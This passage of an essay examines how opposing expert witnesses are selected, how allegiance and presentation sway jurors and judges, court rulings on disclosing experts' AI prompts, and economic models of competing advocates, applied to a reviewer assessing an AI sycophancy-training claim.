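where e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one doctor, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The employer's lawyer does the same in the other direction, so the plus sign becomes a minus.

| Doctors the worker's lawyer consults | Doctors the employer's lawyer consults | Worker's expert | Employer's expert | Midpoint |
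|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45.4% | 14.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 45.4% | 24.4% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 55.1% | 14.6% | 34.8% |

If each side consults ten doctors and hires the one whose estimate helps it most, the court hears estimates of 45% and 15%, although two doctors picked at random would differ by only about 11 points on average. Gross complains that the spermicide trial showed experts in a conflict that did not exist in their field. Selection can create that impression even when every expert gives an honest opinion.

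The midpoint, however, is right on average. It is also more reliable than the average of two doctors picked at random, with a standard deviation of about 4 points instead of 7, because the two lawyers have considered 20 opinions between them. This assumes that opinions are normally distributed, so few are extreme. In a field with a handful of cranks, lawyers who searched widely would find them, and the midpoint could be less reliable.

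When one side consults ten doctors and the other consults two, the midpoint is off by 4.9 points, or 0.49 standard deviations. Consulting a hundred doctors against an opponent's ten shifts it by no more than that. Money therefore matters most against an opponent who can barely afford a second opinion, such as many of the criminal defendants who failed to keep out the prosecution's experts.

A judge who knew how many doctors each side had consulted could correct for the selection, but under the rules judges usually don't learn those numbers. In many disputes, such as whether a drug caused a child's birth defect, a judge also can't choose a position halfway between the two sides, because the answer is yes or no.

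### What happens after hiring

In records of real trials, it is hard to tell whether experts drifted towards the side that hired them or were selected because they already favoured it, since the lawyers chose them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by taking the choice away from lawyers. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files, deceiving some into believing they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

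The experts scored each offender on two common risk-assessment instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires the assessor to judge traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, as one would expect if the effect depends on having room for judgement.

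The largest effect Murrie and colleagues report is a d of 0.85, where d is the difference between the average scores of prosecution and defence experts divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of this size means that the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts do. A randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no allegiance.

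The experiment is good evidence that drift exists, since the experts read identical files and no lawyer had selected them for their views. It is weaker evidence of how much experts drift in real cases. Both groups thought they had a client, so without a neutral group we can't tell whether one side moved or both did. The experts didn't expect to defend their scores in court, and that prospect might have made them more careful. They also didn't go through the long preparation that Gross describes, which might have pushed them further. The averages don't show how many individuals drifted. Murrie and colleagues claim an effect only "among some forensic experts", and all the experts in the study worked in mental health.

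In the disability example, when each side consults ten experts, the two sides' experts end up 3.1 standard deviations apart, over three times the largest gap that drift produced in the experiment. The comparison is rough because the first number comes from a model and the second from an experiment. Still, where lawyers can consult many experts, eliminating allegiance might leave most of the disagreement in place.

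### The case for letting each side hire

Gross dislikes the system but gives the main argument for it, which is that the people who investigate have the strongest incentive to be thorough. The employer's expert has good reason to look for the old X-ray that the worker's expert left out, while a neutral doctor on a flat fee might not bother. Together, the two sides should disclose more than either would alone.

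The court knows which side is paying a hired expert and can allow for that expert's slant, whereas a neutral expert may have leanings that nobody thinks to ask about.

I think the argument from incentives is the better one, as long as both sides can afford to investigate. A court that knows who paid an expert can infer the likely direction of the expert's bias, but not its size. If a judge discounts every hired expert equally, she gives too little weight to one who would have told either side the same thing and too much to one whom a lawyer picked from ten for a favorable opinion. Opposing experts also have little reason to expose a weakness they share, such as a doubtful technique from which both make their living. Economists have formally modeled when competition between opposing sides leads to the truth.

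### An expert who asked ChatGPT for the answer

In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a manufacturing plant in Houston, killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. A degraded welding hose had leaked flammable gas. Homeowners sued, alleging among other things that the industrial company 3M had not properly serviced the plant's gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, to write an expert report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that he earned $475 an hour, or $90,000 in total, for the 30-page report.

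The day before Autenrieth's deposition, the homeowners' lawyers received 14,000 pages of documents. One of the lawyers, Will Moye, quickly scanned them with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found a five-page "Citation Overlay" that looked like chatbot output. The deposition stopped for three hours while Autenrieth gathered about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history.

404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* made the prompts public. Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. The homeowners' side called him as a witness at the trial. He admitted that ChatGPT had created most of the report but stood by his credentials, according to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts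 highlight risk of AI use*. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M, as Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports. The jurors also heard other evidence, so it is unclear how much the chat history contributed to the verdict.

Autenrieth typed the prompts himself, and nothing in these accounts shows that 3M told him what to ask for. But he gave ChatGPT the conclusion before it produced the analysis. Lawyers may need long preparation to turn a human expert into an advocate, whereas one sentence in a prompt was enough to do the same with ChatGPT. Someone reading only the finished report could not have known that the 0% figure came from the request.

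The episode also supports the defence of partisan investigation. Moye had a strong motive to search 14,000 pages at short notice, and no court had ordered anyone to disclose the chats.

### Who may see an expert's prompts

Federal courts have begun to decide when an expert must hand over such records. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell companies in 2021 over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert was Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. In what she described as using "AI as a sieve", her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the documents Shell had produced, and she reviewed the ones it picked out.

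Oreskes used AI much more modestly than Autenrieth did, but filtering documents with it can still slant an expert's opinion. A historian may be fair about every document she reads and still get the story wrong because the prompt missed the others. She would be in the same position as the statistician who saw only the hiring records.

Shell asked for the prompts. CLF replied that Oreskes had used search terms, which it had already disclosed, and that the two sides had agreed not to demand notes and drafts from each other's experts. On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected both arguments. *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints his order. He treated the filtering as part of the expert's method and therefore open to inspection. He did not think the agreement clearly covered prompts, and he pointed out that Kaurov himself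 had used the word "prompt" in a declaration. CLF had to disclose the prompts or, after a diligent search, state in a signed response that it had nothing more to produce.

CLF objected, and the district judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order while he considered the objection. CLF argued that Farrish should have applied the narrower rule on what experts must disclose instead of the general test of relevance. Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* shares some of this concern, comparing the prompts to messages to a research assistant and noting that the order could cover them even if the expert never considered the results. Shell responded that AI deserves no "special, unwritten discovery rules" (quoted in Kim, 2026, *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*).

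On 20 November 2026 Oliver overruled all of CLF's objections and gave it until 18 December to comply. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he added a second ground, that prompts used to select the documents an expert reviews are part of "the basis" for her opinions, which the rules require the report itself to disclose. Shell may gain little from the ruling, because nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. Experts who haven't started work now have a good reason to keep one, although other federal courts are free to rule differently.

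Parties can try to settle the matter in advance. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes an agreed order in *Air-Evac v. Aetna*, issued by the same court and dated 4 November. The order protects prompts and logs, including those of experts, as confidential preparation for the case. But it leaves in place the disclosures that the expert rules require, and on Oliver's reading those would include prompts used to select the evidence.

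Scarinci Hollenbeck suggests that AI-written text for a report may count as a protected draft if the expert took a substantial part in preparing it. An expert who has formed an opinion and wants help with the wording has a reasonable claim to that protection, but the claim is much weaker if he asks the AI system to supply the analysis. Oddly, if a lawyer emailed an expert asking for a finding of no fault, the federal rules would generally protect the email, yet the expert might have to hand over the same request if he typed it into a chatbot.

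For someone reviewing AI research, the chat log is more useful than anything a court usually learns about a human expert. Suppose the developer of the sycophancy method has an AI explainer write ten accounts of it and sends the reviewer the most persuasive one. This takes almost no effort, and it is the same selection as calling the best of ten doctors to testify. A complete log would show the reviewer the instructions and the nine accounts she never received. Someone other than the developer should keep the log, because in both lawsuits the only people who could have kept a full record worked for the side it might embarrass.

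## How jurors and judges decide between opposing experts

Jurors see almost nothing of how a lawyer chose and prepared an expert, so they have to judge the expert by what happens in court. The *Daubert* Court counted on cross-examination, contrary evidence and the judge's instructions to deal with weak testimony, and all three have to do that during the trial.

### What each stage of a trial should reveal

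The lawyer who called the expert questions her first, in direct examination, which shows her opinion at its strongest. She describes her training, what she examined and what she concluded. The lawyer must generally ask open questions, so the jurors hear the explanation in the expert's own words, although the two have usually rehearsed it.

After an expert testifies for one side, the opposing lawyer cross-examines her and may ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("You never examined the patient, did you?"). This should reveal what direct examination left out, such as her fee, data she ignored, or a contradiction with her written report. But lawyers can't testify, so if she insists that her study didn't need a control group, another witness has to tell the jurors that she is wrong.

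The opposing expert can do that, though perhaps not until much later, because each side normally presents its whole case in turn. At the end, the judge explains the law, including which side has to prove what. The judge usually also tells jurors that they may believe all, some or none of an expert's testimony, but these instructions seldom help them with the science.

### When the testimony is hard to follow

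Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish central processing, in which people weigh a speaker's arguments, from peripheral processing, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested whether difficult testimony makes jurors rely on an expert's credentials.

In one experiment, 54 mock jurors watched a one-hour video of a civil trial in which the only question was whether chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer, as he claimed. The worker's expert, a biochemist, had either impressive credentials (prestigious universities, 45 articles and the editorship of a journal) or more modest ones. He gave the same evidence either in plain words such as "liver disease" or in technical terms such as "hepatomegaly". The company's expert was always highly qualified and hard to follow.

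| Language of the worker's expert | His credentials | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Impressive | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Impressive | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

The expert's credentials made a large difference when he used technical language, but no statistically significant difference when he spoke plainly. The expert with impressive credentials was also more convincing in technical language than in plain language.

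The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because each version had only 12 to 16 jurors. The 91% and 64% in the technical versions appear to be 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.18, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this unusual about 18% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001. The probability estimates are stronger evidence. Another limitation is that the jurors heard no cross-examination and did not discuss the case.

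More recent work gives less weight to credentials and more to delivery. In three experiments reported in *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) had a total of 1,853 mock jurors read testimony about touch DNA, the traces a person leaves by handling something. Jurors considered an expert with a PhD more knowledgeable than one with a bachelor's degree, but the degree had no consistent effect on their verdicts. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to decide as the testimony suggested. The causation could run either way, since people who already accept a conclusion may be more easily satisfied by the argument for it.

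In their third experiment, Gittings and colleagues therefore kept the content the same and made the explanation either clear and confident or muddled. The clear version made the expert seem more knowledgeable, but it had no detectable overall effect on verdicts, only an indirect association through perceived expertise. Jurors found the two versions similarly satisfying, however, so a bigger difference in delivery might well have changed more verdicts. That would be more worrying than an effect of credentials, which at least have some connection with knowledge.

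### Whether jurors notice a bad study

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave mock jurors expert evidence based on either a sound study or a flawed one. The flawed studies lacked a control group, contained a confound or were open to bias from the experimenter's expectations. None of these flaws had made a detectable difference to the Florida judges. The jurors rated the sound study more highly than the one without a control group, but not than the other two. When the control group was missing, they were also more likely to think the defendant guilty if a journal had published the study. Publication may have reassured them about the only one of the three flaws they could detect.

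Jurors sometimes fail to notice even that a study has no control group. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Margaret Bull Kovera, who has run many experiments on jurors, describes some in which they missed this flaw. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. If jurors were a random sample of adults, a jury of twelve would almost certainly include someone who could. But recognising the right answer in a survey is easier than noticing during a trial that nobody has mentioned a control group.

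A judge's decision to admit evidence may reassure jurors, much as publication reassures readers. In an experiment described in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018), people thought expert evidence was better and more persuasive if they believed a judge had allowed it at trial. Screening can therefore make bad evidence more convincing when a judge admits it.

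### What cross-examination and a second expert add

Scientifically informed cross-examination can help jurors recognise a simple flaw in a study, such as the lack of a control group, as it did in one experiment described by Kovera. In other experiments, it did not help them recognise that a study failed to measure what it claimed to, or that a psychological test gave unreliable results.

For cross-examination to expose flawed research, someone also has to write scientifically informed questions. When Kovera and her colleagues gave each lawyer either a sound or a flawed study, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, and the study's quality made no difference. The lawyers' plans for cross-examination rarely mentioned flaws in the study's design, and they challenged the good study as often as the bad ones. If lawyers attack sound and flawed research alike, jurors can't infer much from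 an attack on an expert.

Cross-examination can still make jurors doubt an expert. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, ran a simulated trial with jurors at a county courthouse. Jurors found the prosecution's main witness, a forensic dentist, less credible when the defence asked how subjective his interpretations were and whether irrelevant information might have biased him. Those are good questions to ask such a witness, but the drop in credibility doesn't show that jurors can tell a biased expert from a careful one.

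Lora Levett and Kovera (2008) designed an experiment that could separate the two. Members of the public read a trial in which the defence's expert relied on either good or poor research. Some read no reply, some read ordinary testimony from an opposing expert, and some read an opposing expert's criticism of the research methods. According to Hans, jurors recognised some difference in quality between the good and poor research, but the opposing expert did not make them better at it. The opposing expert made them more sceptical of the defence's expert even when her research was good. Kovera's explanation is that the disagreement made jurors doubt that scientists generally accepted the research, and so they doubted both experts.

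An opposing expert who makes jurors more sceptical of all claims can seem to improve their judgment if one counts only the flawed claims they reject. Suppose half of 100 claims are sound, and a juror accepts 60% of the sound claims and 40% of the flawed ones. She accepts 50 claims, of which 20, or 40%, are flawed. If an opposing expert halves both acceptance rates, she accepts 15 sound claims and 10 flawed ones, so 40% of the claims she accepts are still flawed, and she now rejects 15 sound claims she would have accepted. If the expert halves only her acceptance of flawed claims, she accepts 30 sound claims and 10 flawed ones, and the flawed share falls to 25%.

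Other experiments are more encouraging. Hans describes one by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying either that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. General testimony about error rates in fingerprint analysis worked less well. In another study, however, a defence expert reduced the influence of a firearms examiner by describing research on the limits of such examinations. These results show that a rebuttal can reduce the influence of forensic evidence. To show that it helps jurors tell sound evidence from unsound, an experiment also needs a version in which the evidence is sound.

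Kovera reports that jurors became more sensitive to the quality of a study when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to go through the study's flaws and explain why each one undermined the conclusion. In the other experiments, jurors may have understood that the experts disagreed without understanding why.

### Evidence that jurors are more capable

Most mock jurors hear a short trial with no real consequences, and many never deliberate. Real jurors have much more time and a stronger reason to concentrate. Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they considered both the expert and the content of the testimony. The interviews are useful evidence of how jurors think they judge experts, but a juror who believed an expert because of his manner might sincerely remember believing him because of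 his arguments.

Direct observation avoids that problem. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may put written questions to witnesses, and got permission to record the deliberations. According to Hans, the jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation and others probed the basis for the expert's conclusions. Direct examination covers credentials at length, so jurors had less need to ask about them. The questions therefore probably understate how much credentials mattered, but they do show that jurors were trying to follow the science.

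In the recorded deliberations, jurors tried to work out whether the experts were accurate. Those who seemed to understand the evidence best explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence. Similarly, Diamond and Jonathan Casper had found in an earlier mock-jury study of a price-fixing case that people with relevant knowledge were more likely to become leaders. Studies of individual jurors miss this benefit of deliberation. It depends on the other jurors recognising who understands the evidence, which is a smaller version of the problem they face with the experts.

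Richard Lempert examined thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and judged the verdict highly or moderately defensible in eleven, though "defensible" is a weaker standard than "correct". He also explained the failures. In an asbestos trial, the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jurors therefore awarded damages to every plaintiff on the assumption that all would become as ill as the worst affected. In a case about polluted groundwater, a question on the verdict form caused confusion, and the judge's explanation did not clarify it.

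Lempert also thought that the jurors in a trade secrets case had reached mostly sensible views without understanding the chemistry, because they didn't need to understand it as a scientist would to decide the case fairly. That reasoning doesn't apply when the decision is about the scientific claim itself.

### What agreement between judge and jury proves

Researchers have also asked judges who presided over jury trials what verdict they would have given. In the best-known study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials. When they disagreed in criminal trials, it was usually the judge who would have convicted. In civil trials, neither judges nor juries consistently favoured plaintiffs or defendants.

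Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 78% agreement between judge and jury is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose each case has one right answer out of two. In the 22% of cases where judge and jury disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy is 78% plus half of 22%, or 89%. If they are wrong whenever they agree, it is 11%. The second figure is implausible, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

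A narrower estimate needs an assumption about how their errors are related. If judge and jury err independently and are equally likely to be right, with probability p, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.78

and p is about 0.87. Independence is hard to believe, though, since they watch the same witnesses. A jury that shared Judge Shoob's opinion of Bruce Buehler in the spermicide case would have agreed with him, and if Gross is right, both would have been wrong.

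Hans makes a better argument from the same studies. If jurors often misunderstood scientific evidence and judges did not, the two should disagree more in complex cases, but they disagree about equally often in simple and complex ones. This is good evidence that replacing juries with judges would change few verdicts, though the same impressive expert could still mislead both judges and jurors.

A better test is to compare verdicts with the opinions of people who know the subject. According to Hans and Saks, studies of medical malpractice have generally found that juries agree with neutral doctors who assessed the same cases confidentially. The doctors can be wrong too, but their mistakes are less likely to come from an expert's courtroom manner.

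### Judges compared with jurors

A judge sitting without a jury has some practical advantages. She may have heard similar evidence before, can question the witnesses, and can reread the reports before deciding. A jury usually gives only its verdict, but a judge has to explain her decision, as Shoob did, so an appeal court can examine her reasons.

Judges have little advantage over jurors in scientific training. Hans cites a study in which only about 7% of federal judges had a degree in science or technology. Judges deciding what to admit often missed the same flaws in research as jurors. In one set of experiments described by Kovera, the reliability of a psychological test made no difference to judges, lawyers or mock jurors. Hans also reports that judges use many of the same mental shortcuts as other people. In one study, law students and state judges thought better of research on the death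 penalty when its results matched their own opinions.

A judge also decides alone, whereas jurors can correct each other. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye, Dann and colleagues (2010) tested whether discussion helps, using a mock trial about mitochondrial DNA, a type of DNA inherited from the mother that analysts can recover from hair. Jurors understood the evidence moderately well and did better after deliberating. Those with less formal education understood less at the start and gained the most.

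None of this shows whether judges or juries reach the right answer more often. A fair test would give both the same long trial, with a flaw that only the researchers knew about, and let the jurors deliberate. On the existing evidence, someone worried about jurors' grasp of science has little reason to prefer an ordinary judge. Better educated jurors might understand more, but Hans cites research on climate change in which people who knew more science also interpreted it with more bias.

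### Which aids help

The mitochondrial DNA study also tested several aids. Some jurors received notebooks containing the experts' slides and a glossary, some received a checklist to guide their decision, and others could take notes or ask the experts questions. Hans reports that the notebooks and checklists improved performance, while taking notes and asking questions did not. The latter two often help in other studies, but this one-hour trial with two experts may have been too short for notes to matter. Her review doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

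Tutorials look promising, although few researchers have tested them. Judges in patent cases often receive one before the experts testify. In a small study, a video about the patent system greatly increased people's knowledge of it. Some patent lawyers objected that the video reflected the patent office's view and might bias jurors. Any tutorial carries this risk, because whoever writes it can influence the decision before either side has spoken.

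Experts can also present numbers in ways that are harder to misread. Suppose DNA from a crime scene matches the defendant, and one person in 100 would match by chance. Jurors may conclude that there is a 99% chance he is guilty, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. If 10,000 people could have left the DNA, about 100 others would also match, so on this evidence alone the chance that it is his is about one in 101. It would also be wrong to ignore the match, because it reduced the possible sources from 10,000 to about 101. Hans and her colleagues recommend using tables to show this.

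Diamond suggests scheduling opposing experts one after the other, because they might otherwise testify days or weeks apart. Doing so takes little effort and makes their answers easier to compare.

### Signs that a lay judge is following credentials or manner

A lay judge's questions and reasons can help show whether she understands the dispute. A reviewer who accepts the claim that a training method removes sycophancy should be able to say what result would have changed her mind, state the strongest objection, and explain why it fails. If she can only say that the AI explainer was clear, or that an AI monitor had approved the work, she is relying on presentation or on someone else's judgement. It is a bad sign if she becomes more confident as the explanation becomes more technical, as Cooper's jurors did with the impressive expert. If she distrusts both sides equally, whatever the quality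 of their evidence, that suggests she has noticed the disagreement without understanding it.

Remembering an expert's testimony accurately is little evidence of having evaluated it. Cooper's mock jurors averaged about seven correct answers out of ten on questions about the testimony, but they still relied on credentials when the language was difficult. A reviewer can likewise repeat an explainer's arguments accurately without having checked them.

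A more reliable test changes the content and the presentation separately. Some reviewers could receive a mini-paper whose benchmark includes users who are right, while others receive an equally polished version with a flawed benchmark in which every user is mistaken. If both groups accept the claim equally often, the flaw is not affecting their decisions. Another pair could differ only in the developer's reputation or the fluency of the writing. If acceptance rates differ between those two versions, the reviewers are responding to something other than the evidence.

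If reviewers' true acceptance rates are 60% for sound versions and 30% for flawed ones, such a test needs about 40 independent decisions for each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No reviewer should see both versions of the same claim, because comparing them would reveal the flaw.

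## When competition between interested experts leads to the truth

A juror who cannot judge the science might still reach the right answer if each side has a strong enough reason to show her the evidence. Economists have modeled this argument, and their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what each party knows, what it wants and what it can do without penalty.

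### Hiding evidence without forging it

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assumed that a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 10. She knows the number and can prove it, and buyers know that she can. If buyers treated every silent seller as average, a seller with a 10 would prove it. Silence would then mean 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 would prove it too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. A sceptical buyer, who assumes the worst whenever a seller is silent, learns the truth from one self-interested source. But the buyer has to know what the seller could have proved and in which direction the seller would like to mislead her.

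A naive buyer believes whatever evidence she sees and never wonders what is missing. She needs a second party who wants the opposite decision. If she is about to decide wrongly, one of the two parties would prefer the right decision and can lead her to it by producing the evidence the other left out. She doesn't have to know what evidence exists or what each party wants.

Competition between experts leads to the truth only if their interests are sufficiently opposed. If both would prefer the same wrong decision, as two experts who share a doubtful technique might, neither has a reason to correct it. Similarly, in one model in the thesis *Strategic Communication Games*, full revelation is possible if and only if the two senders have opposing biases. Milgrom and Roberts found intermediate cases in which competition is not enough by itself and the listener must also be sceptical.

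### Ten trials of the sycophancy method

Suppose the developer of the sycophancy method tried it ten times with different random settings. It worked in six trials and failed in four. The developer wants the reviewer to think the method is reliable, and a critic wants her to think it is useless. Both have the full results, and each can hide trials from her but not alter them.

| Who presents trials | What the reviewer sees | Naive reviewer's success rate | Sceptical reviewer's success rate |
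|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 6 successes | 100% | 60% |
| Critic only | 4 failures | 0% | 60% |
| Both | 6 successes, 4 failures | 60% | 60% |

The sceptical reviewer gets the right figure from the developer alone because she knows there were ten trials and counts the missing four as failures. If she wrongly believed there were twenty, she would count fourteen failures and arrive at 30%. She could also be unfair to an honest developer. If two of the missing trials had crashed without producing a result and the developer couldn't prove it, she would count them as failures. The naive reviewer who hears both sides doesn't need to know how many trials there were.

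Even with full disclosure, she learns only what the parties know. Six successes in ten trials are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 26% to 88%, on the usual 95% interval. Neither side can narrow that range without more trials, which cost money.

### Why two advocates can be cheaper than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* whether someone who needs information should hire one investigator to look at both sides or two advocates to look at one side each. They assumed that the employer cannot see how hard anyone works and can tie pay only to the final decision.

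In a simplified version of the model, searching for evidence in favour of a claim costs K and succeeds with probability x, and so does searching for evidence against it. The employer accepts the claim if only favourable evidence turns up and rejects it if only unfavourable evidence does. If she gets both kinds or neither, she postpones the decision.

Each advocate receives a bonus when the decision goes her way. For that to happen, she must find something and her opponent must find nothing, which has a probability of x(1 − x). A bonus that just repays her effort is therefore

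advocate's bonus = K / (x(1 − x))

A single investigator has a different problem. She gets a bonus for any firm decision, since paying her for a postponement would reward doing nothing. But once she has searched one side, searching the other may cancel what she found. The second search raises the probability of a firm decision only from x to 2x(1 − x), a gain of x(1 − 2x), so she needs

investigator's bonus = K / (x(1 − 2x))

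If a search costs $100 and succeeds 30% of the time, the two advocates must be paid $200 in total on average, which exactly covers their searches, while the investigator must be paid $350. If a search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus will persuade her to look at both sides.

The advocates' advantage comes from the restriction on pay. If the employer could pay separately for each piece of evidence, the investigator would no longer lose pay by finding evidence for both sides, and in this simple version she would cost the same as the advocates. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward both the information provided and the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. A plausible reason is that someone who already wants one side to win needs less pay to work for it.

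### A reviewer who is both naive and biased

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models jurors who start with a prejudice and treat the evidence as a random sample, although each side has shown only what helps it. These jurors still reach the decision they would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

The model works like repeated coin-flipping, with heads helping one side and tails the other. To apply it to the sycophancy method, suppose the true success rate is 60%, and both the developer and the critic can run as many new trials as they like at $12 each. The developer shows only successes and the critic only failures. The reviewer starts out as if she had already seen one success and four failures, so her first guess is 20%. After that she simply counts:

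estimate = (1 + successes shown) / (5 + successes shown + failures shown)

Moving her estimate from 0 to 100% would gain the developer $2,500 and cost the critic the same amount. Each side keeps running trials until another favourable result would cost more than it is worth. On average, the developer spends $20 on trials for each success, and the critic spends $30 for each failure. They stop when she has seen 29 successes and 16 failures, which puts her estimate at 30/50, or 60%.

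The side that the truth supports can produce favourable evidence with less effort. The side hurt by the reviewer's prejudice gains more from further evidence, so it produces more. If her initial estimate had been 80% instead, the developer would have stopped at 26 successes and the critic at 19 failures, and her final estimate would again have been 60%.

Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, replied that the parties also decide whether to take part. Taking that decision into account, they found that strong prejudices among jurors tended to worsen the quality of the cases filed. Competition may therefore correct a jury's bias during a trial without removing the effect of that bias on which disputes reach court.

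### When refuting a claim costs more than making it

Froeb and Kobayashi's result also needs the two sides to face similar costs. In the example, if p is the true success rate and both sides still produce evidence, the reviewer ends up with

estimate = p × critic's cost / (p × critic's cost + (1 − p) × developer's cost)

where the costs are what each side pays per trial. Equal costs cancel out and leave p. If the critic must pay $24 per trial because he lacks the developer's code and has to rebuild it, the estimate rises from 60% to 75%. At $120 per trial, he gives up and produces nothing, and the reviewer settles at about 82%. Only her initial prejudice against the method keeps her from going higher.

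The same thing happens with the original ten trials if only the developer has the results. Suppose the critic would have to spend $1,000 to find the failures and would gain only $500 by defeating the claim. He stays silent, and the naive reviewer concludes that the method always works. The sceptical reviewer still gets 60%, because she relies on knowing how many trials took place, not on the critic. An independent record of every trial can therefore protect her even when no opponent would gain enough to justify the expense of investigating.

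A large number of claims makes the imbalance worse. If a developer can produce a hundred plausible claims for $10 each, the total is $1,000, but a critic who spends $1,000 on each refutation would need $100,000 to answer them all.

### When the parties can invent results

Suppose the developer can also make up results. He reports ten successes, and the sceptical reviewer, who knows there were ten trials, finds nothing missing. Her scepticism about unreported results doesn't protect her from invented ones, so she concludes that the method always works.

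An honest critic at least shows her that something is wrong, because he reports failures in four trials that the developer lists as successes. But a dishonest critic could report ten failures, leaving her with two complete records that contradict each other on every trial. She would then face Hand's problem of choosing between experts without having their expertise.

She can escape it by rerunning some of the trials, if a false record has consequences. Let G be what the developer gains from a false claim that survives, F the fine if a check exposes it, and c the probability of exposure. Inventing results pays, on average,

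(1 − c)G − cF

so it stops being worthwhile once F exceeds G(1 − c)/c. If half of all false claims come to light, the fine need only exceed the gain. If one in ten does, the fine must be more than nine times the gain.

Evidence that a party can fake may still be useful when faking it is expensive. In the model in Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party actually behaved. For example, a firm that kept proper safety records can hand them over cheaply, while one that didn't would have to fabricate years of them. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody could falsify, even where it exists, is unlikely to be the best choice for the legal system. But he is studying how courts deter bad conduct, and finding the truth has no direct role in his account of that, so a reviewer who wants only the truth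 has more reason to insist on evidence that nobody can forge.

Genuine evidence can also mislead. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) shows that this can happen when a litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence appears to prove. Suppose the developer knows that the benchmark questions leaked into the model's training data. All six successes are real, but they are weak evidence about sycophancy, and a reviewer who takes them at face value will be wrong even if she counts them correctly.

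### When the dispute is about what the evidence means

Opposing experts often agree on the data but disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this kind of dispute. In the model, all the evidence is known, each side proposes an explanation, and the court must adopt one of the two explanations. An explanation's likelihood is the probability of getting this evidence if the explanation is true.

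If the court always recognises the more likely explanation, both sides end up proposing the best one, because an opponent could beat any exaggeration with something more plausible. A court that makes mistakes changes their incentives. The probability that it chooses the plaintiff's explanation is

P(plaintiff wins) = Lₚ^λ / (Lₚ^λ + L_d^λ)

where Lₚ and L_d are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and defendant's explanations, and λ measures the court's ability to tell them apart. At λ = 0 the court is tossing a coin. As λ grows, it becomes nearly certain to choose the likelier explanation.

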